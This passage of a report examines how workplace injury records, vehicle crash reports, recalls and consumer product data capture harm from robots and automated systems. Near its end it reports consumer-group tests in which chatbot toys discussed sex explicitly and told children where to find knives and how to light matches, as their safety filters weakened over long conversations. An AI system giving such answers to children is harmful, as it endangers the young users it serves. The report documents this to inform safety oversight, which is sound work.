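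The federal reports also leave out some states. *Severe Work-Related Injuries in the Oil and Gas Extraction Industry*, which used the same reports, counts 32 states and territories in the data and 22 outside it. Michigan, which runs its own safety program, is among those outside, though it had as many robot deaths as Ohio in Layne's study. The reports therefore omit many workers in one of the main carmaking states.

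Ohio's insurer covers about two-thirds of the state's workers, and most very large employers insure themselves. Those employers probably have many of the robots. The Ohio claims include one death in 20 years, while Layne found six Ohio deaths between 1992 and 2017. Some of the six may have happened before the claims data begin, but others could have happened at self-insured employers.

The periods also differ. Ohio's average of 54 includes the early 2000s, when claims were more frequent, while the federal reports begin in 2015. Comparing only the years they share would probably show a smaller gap.

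The Korean total is another reason not to rank places by these counts. *Robotics in the Workplace* (Hearl, Murashov and colleagues, 2021) describes South Korea as the leader in using robots for production, yet the whole country has fewer recorded robot accidents a year than the Ohio insurer. The Korean sources probably leave out most cuts and bruises, since Ohio is unlikely to have more robot injuries of equal severity.

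### What the narratives leave out about control software

Hearl and colleagues use a fault tree, a diagram of the conditions that must combine to produce an accident, to explain how a caged robot injures someone. A person has to be inside the robot's working area and the robot has to move suddenly. The sudden movement requires power and an unexpected start signal, which may come from a person's action or a failure of the control mechanism. Faulty hardware or a programming error may cause the control failure.

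An injury narrative usually has enough detail to classify the robot but not to establish why the accident happened. In an example from Suresh and colleagues, a worker was reaching under an automated guided vehicle for a safety switch when the wheel ran over the worker's hand. They coded the vehicle as mobile, autonomous, uncaged and powered. These codes are reasonable, but they don't explain why the wheel moved. A coworker might have restarted the vehicle, a sensor might have failed to detect the hand, or the vehicle might have had no sensor there at all.

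The Ohio narratives often lacked even simpler facts. In 55% of the claims, reviewers could not determine whether the robot was in a cage, and in 33% they could not determine whether its power was on. Where the power status was known, it was off in 28% of cases. An accident with an unpowered robot is still robot-related, but the robot's software was not running and could not have caused it directly. Counting all 1,076 claims as failures of robot control would therefore be a serious mistake.

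Suresh and colleagues classify 76% of the claims as "collaborative". The category covers applications such as assembly, material handling, inspection and welding, which describe the task more than the machine. The figure may mislead readers who take it as the share of claims involving cobots, the newer arms that are meant to work safely beside people without a fence. Many of the robots were probably conventional industrial arms with a worker nearby. The Ohio claims start in 2001, whereas Hearl and colleagues date the introduction of one early commercial cobot, Universal Robots' UR5, to 2009, and then only in Denmark and Germany.

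The contrasting category, "autonomous/automatic", contains 3% of the claims. This figure does not show that autonomous behavior causes few injuries, because conventional robot arms also move automatically and neither category indicates whether a robot ran a fixed program or a learned model. Even a perfect keyword search for robots would therefore not show how many injuries involved AI.

Missing technical detail can also lead analysts to blame people. Lee and colleagues attributed 237 of the Korean accidents to unsafe behavior, including 148 in which someone entered a dangerous place. They attributed the other 132 to unsafe conditions. The largest group of these was "maloperation", a term they use for both worker mistakes and robot malfunctions. A study of control failures would need to separate the two.

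After an accident, it is easy to see that a worker was inside a fence, but a bad signal may leave no visible trace. The same bias could affect a 1987 analysis of 32 robot incidents, which Hearl and colleagues summarize. It attributed most injuries to poor workplace design and human error rather than to sensor or engineering failures. That conclusion may be correct for the simple robots of the time, but brief reports would tend to lead to it even if it were wrong.

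NIOSH acknowledged in *Occupational Robotics Research Prioritization* (2018) that injury data systems lack detailed information on how robot accidents happen. Sanders and colleagues asked for more structured and detailed narratives in OSHA's severe injury reports, and Suresh and colleagues suggested adding the robot's model number. A model number would help investigators look up the robot's sensors and controls, but they would still need its software version and logs to find out what it did during the accident.

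### Injuries from software that sets the pace

Whoever writes the injury narrative will probably mention a robot that breaks someone's wrist, but probably not software that makes people work faster. In many warehouses, a program assigns each task, times it and flags workers who fall behind, which researchers call *algorithmic management*. Coders would class a shoulder strain from months of lifting at the required pace as overexertion, like the nurse's back strain in the national survey, and the codes would not show that software set the pace.

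The Ohio study came close to this kind of injury. Its 222 overexertion claims include injuries from repetitive or forceful movements while loading and unloading parts for a robot. The robot's speed may have set the pace for some of these workers, but the researchers found the claims because the text mentioned a robot. Injuries to people who work from a handheld scanner would be much harder to find. A search for "scanner" would return claims from people who tripped over one, and a search for "rate" or "quota" would miss everyone who wrote only that their back hurt after lifting.

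The limits institutions set on their research may add to the gap. NIOSH said in its 2018 notice that its robotics center would not address "algorithms that do not involve machine movement". Its example was software that writes news stories, but the wording also seems to exclude a program that only sets a worker's quota.

Researchers can avoid having to decide whether software caused a particular strain by comparing injury rates between workplaces, but they need to find workplaces that are similar in other respects. Warehouses with robots may be newer, handle smaller items or hire more inexperienced people, and any of these could change the injury rate.

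Amazon's warehouses have received the most attention. In many of them, mobile robots bring shelves to workers who stand at fixed stations. This saves a lot of walking but also lets workers pick items faster and repeat the same movements more often. In *How Amazon Hid Its Safety Crisis*, Will Evans (2020) of the news organization Reveal analyzed internal injury records from 150 Amazon warehouses. From 2016 to 2019, the rate of serious injuries, meaning those that led to time off or restricted duties, was about 50% higher in warehouses with robots than in those without.

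Amazon disputed Reveal's account and said that robots make its warehouses safer. It has also said that its injury rates look high because it records injuries aggressively and is cautious about letting injured people return to their usual work. These practices could raise Amazon's rates relative to other companies'. They are a weaker explanation for a difference between Amazon warehouses with and without robots, unless those with robots also record injuries more thoroughly.

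In *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2025) used OSHA injury data on Amazon warehouses and found that robotic warehouses had about 40% fewer severe injuries and 77% more non-severe ones. This fits the change in the work, since workers in robotic warehouses face fewer hazards from moving around and do more repetitive tasks at a station.

Whether total injuries rise or fall depends on the initial share that are severe. Suppose a conventional warehouse has 50 severe and 50 non-severe injuries a year. With these percentages, a robotic warehouse would have 30 severe and about 89 non-severe injuries, so the total would rise from 100 to 119 even though severe injuries fell. The total would fall only if severe injuries had made up more than about two-thirds of the original number. Robots could therefore appear to make a warehouse safer in records limited to severe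 injuries, but more dangerous in records that also include minor ones.

The results of Burtch and colleagues may differ from Reveal's partly because the two defined serious cases differently, and partly because one accounted better for other differences between warehouses. Neither comparison can separate the effect of the robots from the effect of the quotas that came with them, and a warehouse could install the same robots but ask people to work more slowly.

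Direct evidence on pace is harder to obtain because companies hold most of the data. In December 2024, the majority staff of the US Senate's labor committee published *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"*, a report on Amazon's warehouses. It described Project Soteria, an internal Amazon study that found a link between the pace of work and injuries. Amazon called the report factually wrong and said a second internal team had reviewed Project Soteria's analysis and found it invalid. Outsiders would need the data behind both analyses, including individual work rates and injuries, to judge which team was right.

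### Regional studies of robot adoption

Keyword searches also can't count the injuries that robots prevent, because they only find injuries that happened. If a robot takes over a job that used to hurt five people a year and injures one person itself, the search will find that one injury but not the five the robot prevented. Comparisons between regions can capture both effects.

*Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health* (Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues, 2022) estimated each US local labor market's exposure to robots from its mix of industries and the spread of robots in those industries. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure, a typical difference between areas, was associated with about 1.2 fewer injuries a year per 100 workers. Suresh and colleagues report that the same research found a 4% decline in the physical intensity of jobs and a 5% decline in disability in Germany.

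These results are compatible with the Ohio claims. Robots can injure people and still reduce total injuries by taking over dangerous work. But an area-wide average does not show that any particular robot is safe, and other kinds of harm may not fall along with injuries. Gihleb and colleagues also found more drug- and alcohol-related deaths and more mental health problems in US areas with greater robot exposure. An employer's injury log would rarely include such harm, especially if it affected people who had lost their jobs.

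The effect may also change over time. Suresh and colleagues cite research on developing countries in which injury rates rose in the first years after industries introduced robots, then fell as safety regulation developed. Studies that covered only the early years could therefore find the opposite of longer studies. This regional evidence all concerns industrial robots, and it may not apply to warehouses where people do the lifting at a pace set by software.

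## Vehicle crash reports triggered by automation, and software recalls

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, has required companies to report certain crashes on US public roads that happened while an automated system was driving or shortly after it stopped. This rule, the Standing General Order, is the clearest example of a reporting requirement triggered by automation. Because the manufacturer has to state whether the system was on, researchers have less to guess than they do with workplace injury records, where they often have to infer from a sentence or two whether software was controlling the machine.

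### Which crashes companies must report

Only the companies that NHTSA names in the order must follow it, and there were 106 of them in May 2026. The order covers two kinds of system. An automated driving system, like those in Waymo's robotaxis, does all the driving, at least in some places or conditions. Test cars with such a system fall under the same rules even if a safety driver is behind the wheel. A Level 2 driver assistance system, such as Tesla's Autopilot, can steer and control speed at the same time, but the driver must watch the road throughout.

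Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the version now in force, a crash is reportable only if the system was engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the crash began and the end of the crash. A crash falls inside this window if the driver turned the system off 20 seconds before hitting a barrier, but not if the driver turned it off 40 seconds before. A failed attempt to turn the system on also counts. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice that responds to public comments, NHTSA defended the 30 seconds as allowing for the handover between car and driver and for confusion about which of them is in control.

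The crash must also be severe enough. For both kinds of system, companies must report a crash within five calendar days if someone dies or is taken to the hospital for treatment, an airbag deploys, or the crash involves a collision with a "vulnerable road user" such as a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. For automated driving systems, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle is towed away. Companies must report less severe crashes of automated driving systems by the 15th of the following month if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. Crashes with less damage must be reported only if the automated vehicle was the only vehicle involved or if it struck something.

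A crash can be reportable even if the automated car touched nothing, such as when its braking allegedly made another car hit a cyclist. The reporting deadline runs from the day the company receives "notice" of the crash, which includes news stories, customer complaints and lawsuits, whether or not the company has checked them. Fines for late, incomplete or untruthful reports can reach $27,874 per violation per day.

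These reporting requirements apply regardless of fault. In September 2026 an SUV crossed three lanes of a Los Angeles intersection, against the direction of traffic, and hit a slowing Waymo head-on. According to the company's report, reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*, Waymo had to file because the SUV's driver went to the hospital. In October a pickup truck going the wrong way on a one-way street in Atlanta made a turn, and its trailer hit a stationary Waymo. Waymo filed that report, also reproduced by The Machine Record, because the Waymo's passenger went to the hospital. The AI was operating in both cases, but nothing in Waymo's account suggests that it contributed to either crash.

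### What changed in 2025

The third amendment took effect on June 16, 2025. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) explains that companies had needed staff on call at weekends to meet a one-day deadline, while the agency often took several days to follow up.

| | Before June 16, 2025 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital transport or vulnerable road user | One day, with an update within ten days | Five days, and the road user must have been struck |
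| Airbag deployment | Five days | Five days |
| Tow-away | Five days, both kinds of system | Five days, automated driving systems only |
| Other crashes of automated driving systems | Monthly, however minor | Monthly, with the $1,000 test and its exceptions |
| Several companies responsible for one vehicle | Each reports | One reports, unless another has different information |
| Nothing to report that month | Company confirms this | No filing |

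The new test for minor crashes changes the mix of reports as well as their number. NHTSA wanted to filter out many cases in which another driver bumped a stationary automated car. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), examined 736 crashes involving automated driving systems from 2021 to 2024. The automated car was stationary in 429 of them. Since a minor crash between two vehicles now counts only if the automated one hit the other, the share of reports in which the automated vehicle hits something should rise even if its driving stays the same. Anyone who compares reports from before and after June 2025 has to allow for this.

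NHTSA considered 14 comments on the order in spring 2026 and kept it unchanged. The order runs until April 2028, three years after NHTSA issued it, and the agency plans to make it a permanent regulation.

The agency turned down a request to add near misses, so operators don't have to report dangerous behavior without an impact under the order. For example, if a robotaxi blocks an ambulance without touching anything, its operator has nothing to report. In July 2026 the head of NHTSA spoke of a "clear pattern" of self-driving cars interfering with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026).

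### Current counts, and why they do not rank companies

Companies had filed 3,773 reports on automated driving systems (ADS) for crashes up to August 2026. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) kept only the latest version of each report, dropped crashes in parking lots and those without confirmed engagement, and merged reports of the same crash. That left 2,668 crashes on public roads. Further exclusions, such as events that were not really crashes, left 828 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and 1,622 from the following 20 months. The number rose even though the reporting threshold became stricter partway through.

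The best current figure for driver assistance is NHTSA's estimate of 3,704 crash reports a year, which the agency says matches what it has received under the revised rules. NHTSA also expects 5,425 reports a year on automated driving systems, more than companies filed in the order's first five years. That figure is not a count of crashes but a projection used to calculate paperwork, presumably with fast-growing robotaxi fleets in mind.

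Most driver assistance crash reports involve Teslas. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) attributes this more to the size of Tesla's fleet than to a higher risk per mile. The number of reports also depends on how companies learn of crashes. NHTSA explains on its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* data page that some cars send crash data to the manufacturer almost immediately, while other manufacturers rely on owners to call and say that the system was on. Suppose one company's cars have 100 reportable crashes and transmit data on all of them, while another's have 200 but the company hears of only 20. The first company would file five times as many reports despite having half as many crashes.

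The order does not require companies to report their fleet size or mileage. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in the city tripled as its fleet grew, while its crashes per mile fell. NHTSA declined some commenters' requests to collect mileage. It said that the order provides early warning of defects and was not designed for "apples-to-apples" scorecards, and that it can request mileage when it investigates a company.

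Because the crash reports don't include mileage, outsiders have to take it from other sources to estimate crash rates. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a post on a blog critical of Tesla, Motorhead (2026) counts 950 driver assistance crashes with airbag deployments in Teslas from January to September 2026. That was an increase of 160% on highways and 186% elsewhere, and Motorhead argues that crashes grew faster than miles. The 2025 amendment can't explain the increase, because airbag crashes were reportable both before and after it. But the crash counts appear to cover all of Tesla's driver assistance, whereas the mileage comes from Tesla's reports on one product, Full Self-Driving. If so, dividing the crashes by those miles doesn't give a valid crash rate.

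The counts also don't show who caused the crashes. Teoh and colleagues read the narratives and judged that the automated vehicle was the primary contributor in 52 of their 736 crashes, possibly in another 25, and not in the rest, about nine out of ten.

### Waymo's crash rate compared with human drivers

Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, so researchers can calculate its crashes per mile. Waymo's own staff did so first, and Jang summarizes two of their papers, both by Kusano and colleagues. The first, from 2024, covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than human benchmarks. The second extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and found that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

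Insurance claims offer a check that does not depend on crash reports. A study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, summarized in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), covered 25.3 million miles. It found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers overall. Compared with newer cars with modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%. By September 2026, Waymo claimed 95% fewer serious crashes than humans, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026).

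The IIHS study matters most here because Waymo did not write it. Its main difficulty was that robotaxi companies report scrapes that an ordinary driver would never mention to the police. Teoh and colleagues therefore read each narrative and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident, ignoring the cost of exposed sensors. They answered yes or maybe for 159 of the 736 crashes, or 22%. Of those 159, 64 involved Waymos with no human driver. Waymo's driverless fleet had covered about 50 million miles. The study compared it with all human driving off freeways in the same urban areas and years, about 222 billion miles.

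| Crash involvement | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All police-reportable | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Nonfatal injury | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
| Rear-ended another vehicle | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Was rear-ended | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Involved a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |
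| Fatal | 0 | 0.00 | 0.02 | – |

A ratio of 0.32 means that Waymo's rate was 68% lower, and the interval puts the reduction between 60% and 75%. The evidence for fewer crashes and fewer injury crashes is strong. For cyclists, three crashes are too few to show whether Waymo is better or worse. The absence of deaths is also only weak evidence that Waymo is safer. A fleet with the same fatal crash rate as human drivers would average about one fatal crash involvement in 50 million miles, so it would have a roughly one-in-three chance of recording none over that distance.

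Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was slightly higher, based on only two crashes. The smaller reduction in San Francisco may be due to the human benchmark, which seems to leave out many minor crashes there. More than half of the recorded human crashes in San Francisco involved an injury, compared with 29% in Phoenix. Arizona also has a lower damage threshold for police reports, $300 compared with $1,000 in California. For injury crashes alone, the reductions were much closer, at 76% in San Francisco and 81% in Phoenix.

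The human averages used as a benchmark include drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, and Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) argues that beating those averages is too low a standard for a city street. Teoh and colleagues accept that a lower rate than humans does not make a fleet "safe", but they defend the comparison because it reflects how people actually drive. Careful, sober drivers would be a harder benchmark, but there are no mileage data for them.

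Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human crashes. Waymo may drive more on slow streets, which would tend to make its crashes less severe, but nobody has published the mileage by speed limit needed to check this.

In 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes, the car was empty. Jang estimated that this accounts for about 42% of the difference between automated and human-driven vehicles in the share of crashes that injure someone. The injury ratio of 0.19 therefore overstates how much more safely the software drives, although the public still benefits from the injuries that empty cars avoid.

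The least certain step is judging what a reasonable person would report. Jang had a language model apply a written version of that test to a matching set of crashes. The model selected 26.8% of them, compared with the 21.6% selected by the IIHS researchers. If the same difference applied to Waymo's driverless crashes, the overall reduction would be about 60% instead of 68%. There would still be a reduction, but its exact size depends on who reads the crash narratives.

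None of this applies to other companies, because they publish little or no mileage. Jang instead compared types of crash, which requires no mileage data. Among crashes from 2021 to 2024 with nobody driving from inside the car, the share involving only one vehicle was between 0.19 and 0.56 times the human share, depending on the definitions used. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the automated car hit the other vehicle about an eighth as often as it was hit, whereas human drivers are in each position equally often. A company with a high crash rate could have the same ratios, because they describe only the mix of crashes.

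### Incomplete, late and redacted reports

All of these studies depend on what companies choose to write in their reports. The most serious known reporting failure followed a crash in San Francisco on October 2, 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's reports under the order described the collision but left out the dragging.

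Cruise's account left out the part of the crash for which the software was most clearly responsible. A human driver had caused the first impact, so an analyst who relied on that account could reasonably have grouped the crash with the wrong-way SUV in Los Angeles. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million civil penalty. That November, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, it admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and accepted a $500,000 fine.

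In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla after finding that it had submitted numerous crash reports several months or more after the crashes happened. Most of the reports had been due within one or five days of Tesla learning of the crash. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. Because the deadline starts when a company learns of a crash, a company without telemetry can report long after a crash and still comply. That explanation is less plausible for a manufacturer whose cars transmit data. Late reporting also leaves crashes missing from the most recent months, so comparisons that include those months may show an improvement that disappears once the reports arrive.

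Redaction affects far more reports. Companies may ask NHTSA to keep confidential three fields that are important for attribution: the version of the automated system, whether the car was operating within the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative. Teoh and colleagues found that nearly every narrative had redactions and that some were missing entirely. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) raised the same problem with federal records of three deaths. The headline names two products, and a reader who cannot see the version field may be unable to tell which one was engaged.

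Even an unredacted narrative is the company's version of events. Jang tested how much this matters by having the language model decide from the text which vehicle had struck the other. The coded damage locations indicated that the automated car was the striking vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified it as such in only seven of them. Although the model was instructed to use only the points of contact, its answers tended to follow the company's framing. The narratives also omit information. Of the 512 crashes whose coded fields named a police agency, 237 had narratives with no indication that police were involved.

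NHTSA looks for missing reports by comparing those it has received with police records, news stories and consumer complaints. It has rejected calls for independent verification, saying this would delay the early warning the order is meant to provide.

### How a software defect becomes a recall

A crash report can lead to an investigation and then a recall, but a recall requires a separate decision that the vehicle has a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety. The manufacturer usually makes that decision, often under pressure from NHTSA, though the agency can also order a recall. US law treats driving software as vehicle equipment, so a software error can be a defect just as a cracked brake line can.

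Once a manufacturer decides that a safety defect exists, it has five working days to file a defect notice. The notice must identify the vehicles, estimate the percentage that have the defect, and describe the defect, its risk and the remedy. It must also list the events that led to the decision, including relevant warranty claims and field reports.

Recall rules require only limited information about cause. NHTSA's form has a box for the cause of the defect, but some manufacturers enter only "NR", for "not reported". A notice about software can describe what the car does wrong without naming the component that failed, such as a vision model or a planning rule. It also does not have to show that the defect caused any particular crash. A recall is still better evidence for attribution than a crash report, because the company has formally accepted that its product behaves dangerously.

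In the fall of 2025, for example, NHTSA opened an investigation after bystanders' video from Atlanta showed a Waymo driving around a school bus that had stopped with its lights flashing. The school district in Austin then reported a series of similar violations there, recorded by cameras on its buses. In December 2025 Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles because their software could let them pass a stopped school bus. Waymo said that nobody had been hurt. The Standing General Order did not require any reports of these events because the cars hit nothing.

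### What over-the-air fixes do to the recall count

Waymo had finished updating the software on all 3,067 affected cars by November 17, weeks before the recall became public, and nobody had to bring a car to a workshop. A defect that a company fixes with a wireless update still legally requires a notice, just as a defective airbag does, and NHTSA tracks both under the same recall rules.

When a recall is for a faulty part, the number of vehicles recalled is a rough guide to how many may still be dangerous, though fewer remain so as owners slowly take them to dealers. A software mistake usually affects every car running the same version, so the number recalled mostly reflects the size of the fleet. Tesla's recall of Autopilot in December 2023 covered about two million cars, several hundred times as many as Waymo's, but that ratio doesn't show which defect was worse.

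Recall counts leave out some software fixes. Companies that run automated cars update their software often, and an update that makes a car brake earlier for pedestrians could be a routine improvement or the repair of a defect. It becomes a recall only if the company concludes that the old behavior was an unreasonable risk or NHTSA pushes for a recall. As a result, a company that files a notice for every doubtful case will look worse in these counts than one that releases the same fixes without filing.

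A completed recall shows only that the cars received the update. The Austin school district reported that Waymos made more illegal passes after November 17. In April 2024, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether Tesla's Autopilot remedy was adequate, after crashes involving cars that had already received it.

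## Consumer product complaints, emergency room data and recalls

Carmakers must report certain crashes because an automated system was on, but no such rule applies to robot lawn mowers, smart ovens or talking toys. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the US agency responsible for most household goods, learns about accidents involving these products from companies, the public and a sample of hospital emergency rooms.

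### The duty to report a hazard

Section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act requires manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers to tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) about a product that breaks a safety rule, has a defect that could create a substantial risk of injury, or poses an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. They must report within 24 hours of obtaining the information. A company that is unsure may investigate first, normally for at most 10 working days, but CPSC staff advise, "when in doubt, report."

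A company can be required to report a hazard before anyone is hurt. For example, a manufacturer would probably have to report test results showing that its robot mower often mistook a child's foot for grass. When someone is injured, the company usually has to report it only if it concludes that the injury points to a defect or an unreasonable risk. Choking is an exception. If a child chokes on a small part of a toy and stops breathing or needs medical treatment, the company must report the event.

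One report under section 15(b) may therefore represent no injuries or many. In 2023 the exercise equipment company Peloton agreed to pay a penalty of about $19 million, mostly for failing to report promptly that its Tread+ treadmill could pull people underneath it. By the time Peloton notified the agency, it knew of more than 150 cases in which the treadmill had pulled in people, pets or objects, and a child had died.

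### What section 6(b) keeps from the public

Outsiders cannot search these reports because Section 6(b)(5) of the same law bars CPSC from disclosing them unless it has filed a complaint against the product, reached a settlement, published a health or safety finding, or obtained the manufacturer's consent. CPSC generally can't tell one company whether another in the same supply chain has already reported the hazard. If five toy brands used the same faulty speech software, CPSC might hold five reports while each company believed its problem was isolated.

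Under section 6(b)(1), before the agency publishes other information that identifies a manufacturer, it must usually give the company at least 15 days to comment and take reasonable steps to make sure the information is accurate and fair. Staff follow this procedure even for statistics. *Toy-Related Deaths and Injuries* (Bragg, 2024), the agency's report for 2023, has a stamp on its cover clearing it for release under that section.

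A reasonable argument for secrecy is that the agency decides many of the reported defects need no correction, and publishing every report would punish the companies that reported early. But secrecy also means that researchers learn of a hazard only once it leads to a recall or a public warning.

### Public complaints

CPSC's complaint website, SaferProducts.gov, opened in 2011 and makes much more information public, because Congress exempted its reports from most of section 6(b). Consumers, doctors, child care providers and officials can report an injury or a risk of one, so near misses qualify. The agency sends each complete report to the manufacturer, normally within five business days, and publishes it ten business days later. The manufacturer can add a comment or argue that the report is materially inaccurate. CPSC does not guarantee that the reports are accurate.

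The form has fields for the product, its maker and an account of what happened, but none for AI. A parent whose robot vacuum dragged a lamp onto a toddler would have to mention the robot's navigation in the narrative, and most parents would not know what had gone wrong with it. Wei and Heim cite a poll in which Europeans rarely reported product problems to a government agency. If Americans are similar, few parents would file a report at all.

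### How 20 hospital cases become a national estimate

Emergency room data include injuries whether or not anyone complains about the product. Under the National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS), a coordinator at each participating hospital reads the day's emergency records and selects injuries that involve consumer products. The coordinator then codes the product and the patient's details and writes a brief narrative (Griffin, *Modernization or Misstep?*, Consumer Federation of America, 2026). The agency investigates further in fewer than 1% of cases, according to Senator Markey's office (2026).

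The hospitals are a random sample within each of five groups, so each recorded case can represent others that the system did not record. A case's basic weight is the number of hospitals in its group divided by the number sampled. The hospital numbers below come from a description of the sample that CPSC (2025) gave the White House budget office. The injury counts are invented, and could be cuts from robot mowers in one year.

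| Hospital group | Hospitals in the US | Sampled | Weight | Invented cases | Estimated injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2,984 | 43 | 69.4 | 5 | 347 |
| Medium | 860 | 26 | 33.1 | 3 | 99 |
| Large | 528 | 12 | 44.0 | 3 | 132 |
| Very large | 286 | 11 | 26.0 | 5 | 130 |
| Children's | 65 | 8 | 8.1 | 4 | 33 |
| Total | 4,723 | 100 | – | 20 | 741 |

The quarter of cases that come from small hospitals account for nearly half of the estimate, which is why CPSC warns against comparing raw case counts. The real weights are larger than these because the agency adjusts for hospitals that do not take part. CPSC's *NEISS Data Highlights* shows that only 77 of the 100 sampled hospitals reported in 2024.

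The agency calculates a 95% confidence interval as

estimate ± 1.96 × estimate × CV

where CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard error divided by the estimate. With a CV of 0.35, the 741 mower injuries would have an interval from about 233 to 1,249. CPSC considers an estimate unstable if it is below 1,200, rests on fewer than 20 cases or has a CV above 33%, so this one would fail on two counts.

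New products will often have this problem. Suppose AI toys sent 300 children a year to emergency rooms across the country. Roughly one hospital in 60 reports, so the sample would contain about five of these children, or somewhat more because the sample includes a larger share of children's hospitals. Even if every case were coded correctly, the agency could not publish a reliable estimate.

### Product codes for a robot mower and a smart oven

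The coding is far from perfect for this purpose, because product codes describe what an object is, not how it is controlled. In a CPSC example quoted by Griffin, a coordinator uses one code for a walk-behind mower and another for a riding mower. A robot mower fits neither, so the coordinator would presumably choose a code for other or unspecified power mowers, which would also include ordinary mowers that were poorly described.

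Injuries involving smart appliances are even harder to identify in the data. If an oven turned itself on through a software fault and burned someone, the coordinator would code it as an oven. The narrative might mention the fault if the patient did and a nurse wrote it down, but emergency room staff can treat the burn without knowing why the oven was hot.

The codes also do not show whether the product caused the injury, as the National Safety Council's *Consumer Product Injuries* cautions about NEISS records. Stairs, ramps, landings and floors were associated with about 3.1 million injuries in 2024, though few of those structures were defective. Likewise, someone hurt by tripping over a robot vacuum in its charging dock would be counted in the figures for vacuum cleaners, even though its AI system played no part in the fall.

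### A new hospital system and a smaller agency

CPSC is replacing this system, which includes about 70 hospitals and none in 14 states, with a remodeled version called NEISS-R. CPSC (2026) announced in July that NEISS-R would collect electronic health records from all 50 states and take full effect by the beginning of 2027. *Trump Administration Demands Hospitals Share Emergency Room Records* (Seitz, Rosenfeld and Tahir, 2026) describes an internal memo that set a target of at least 100 hospitals sending detailed records by the end of 2026.

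Data from more hospitals would make rare accidents easier to detect, including those involving new kinds of robot. But the change will probably interrupt the statistical series, as the new injury codes did for workplace data. Faster transfer also won't add facts that nobody wrote down. If the doctor wrote only "cut by mower", an AI tool cannot determine from the note whether the mower steered itself.

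Privacy is the main dispute so far. Seitz and colleagues found that the agency wanted hospitals to give a contractor, Konza Health, the names, addresses and diagnoses of all emergency patients. The July announcement includes promises to collect only the minimum necessary data and to support removing identities before the data reach the agency. Markey called for an immediate suspension in his letter, and Product Safety Letter (2026), a trade publication, reported that four Democratic legislators asked for a pause on November 9.

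The agency has fewer people to manage the change. Griffin cites a KFF Health News analysis showing that one in five career employees left during the first 16 months of President Trump's second term. In May 2025 Trump fired three Democratic commissioners, and the agency lacked a quorum until two new members joined, no later than September 2026, according to CPSC's *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026). A judge closed the fired commissioners' lawsuit on November 30, as Bicycle Retailer and Industry News' *Fired CPSC commissioners' case officially closed by judge* (2026) reports. Consumer Reports' *Demand a Stronger Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2026), a petition based on the organization's investigation, describes the agency as smaller, slower and less accessible to the public. CPSC staff have still been working on voluntary standards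 for AI and other products.

### Toys that give dangerous advice

In November 2026 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published tests of seven chatbot toys. Two of them, the GoLabs AI Panda and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, discussed sex explicitly and described where to find hazardous household items. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that the panda listed ten places in a house to look for knives and explained how to light a match. The toys' safety filters became less reliable as conversations went on.

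Amazon, Walmart and Macy's then pulled the flagged products, according to Belsky (2026), in *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations*. Pulling a toy from sale is not a recall, because the store has not declared it defective and children who already own it can still talk to it. The tests are good evidence that these two products can give such answers, but they covered only seven toys and used adult testers, so they can't show how often children hear them.

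In January 2026, three senators asked the U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) to protect children from AI toys. In a speech to a toy trade fair the following month, Acting Chairman Peter A. Feldman said that "injury" had always meant physical injury at the agency (Feldman, 2026). He added that CPSC had no authority over mental, emotional or psychological harm, or over physical harm unless a product's "physical characteristics or operation" proximately caused it. Companies must still report physical hazards from AI toys under section 15(b).

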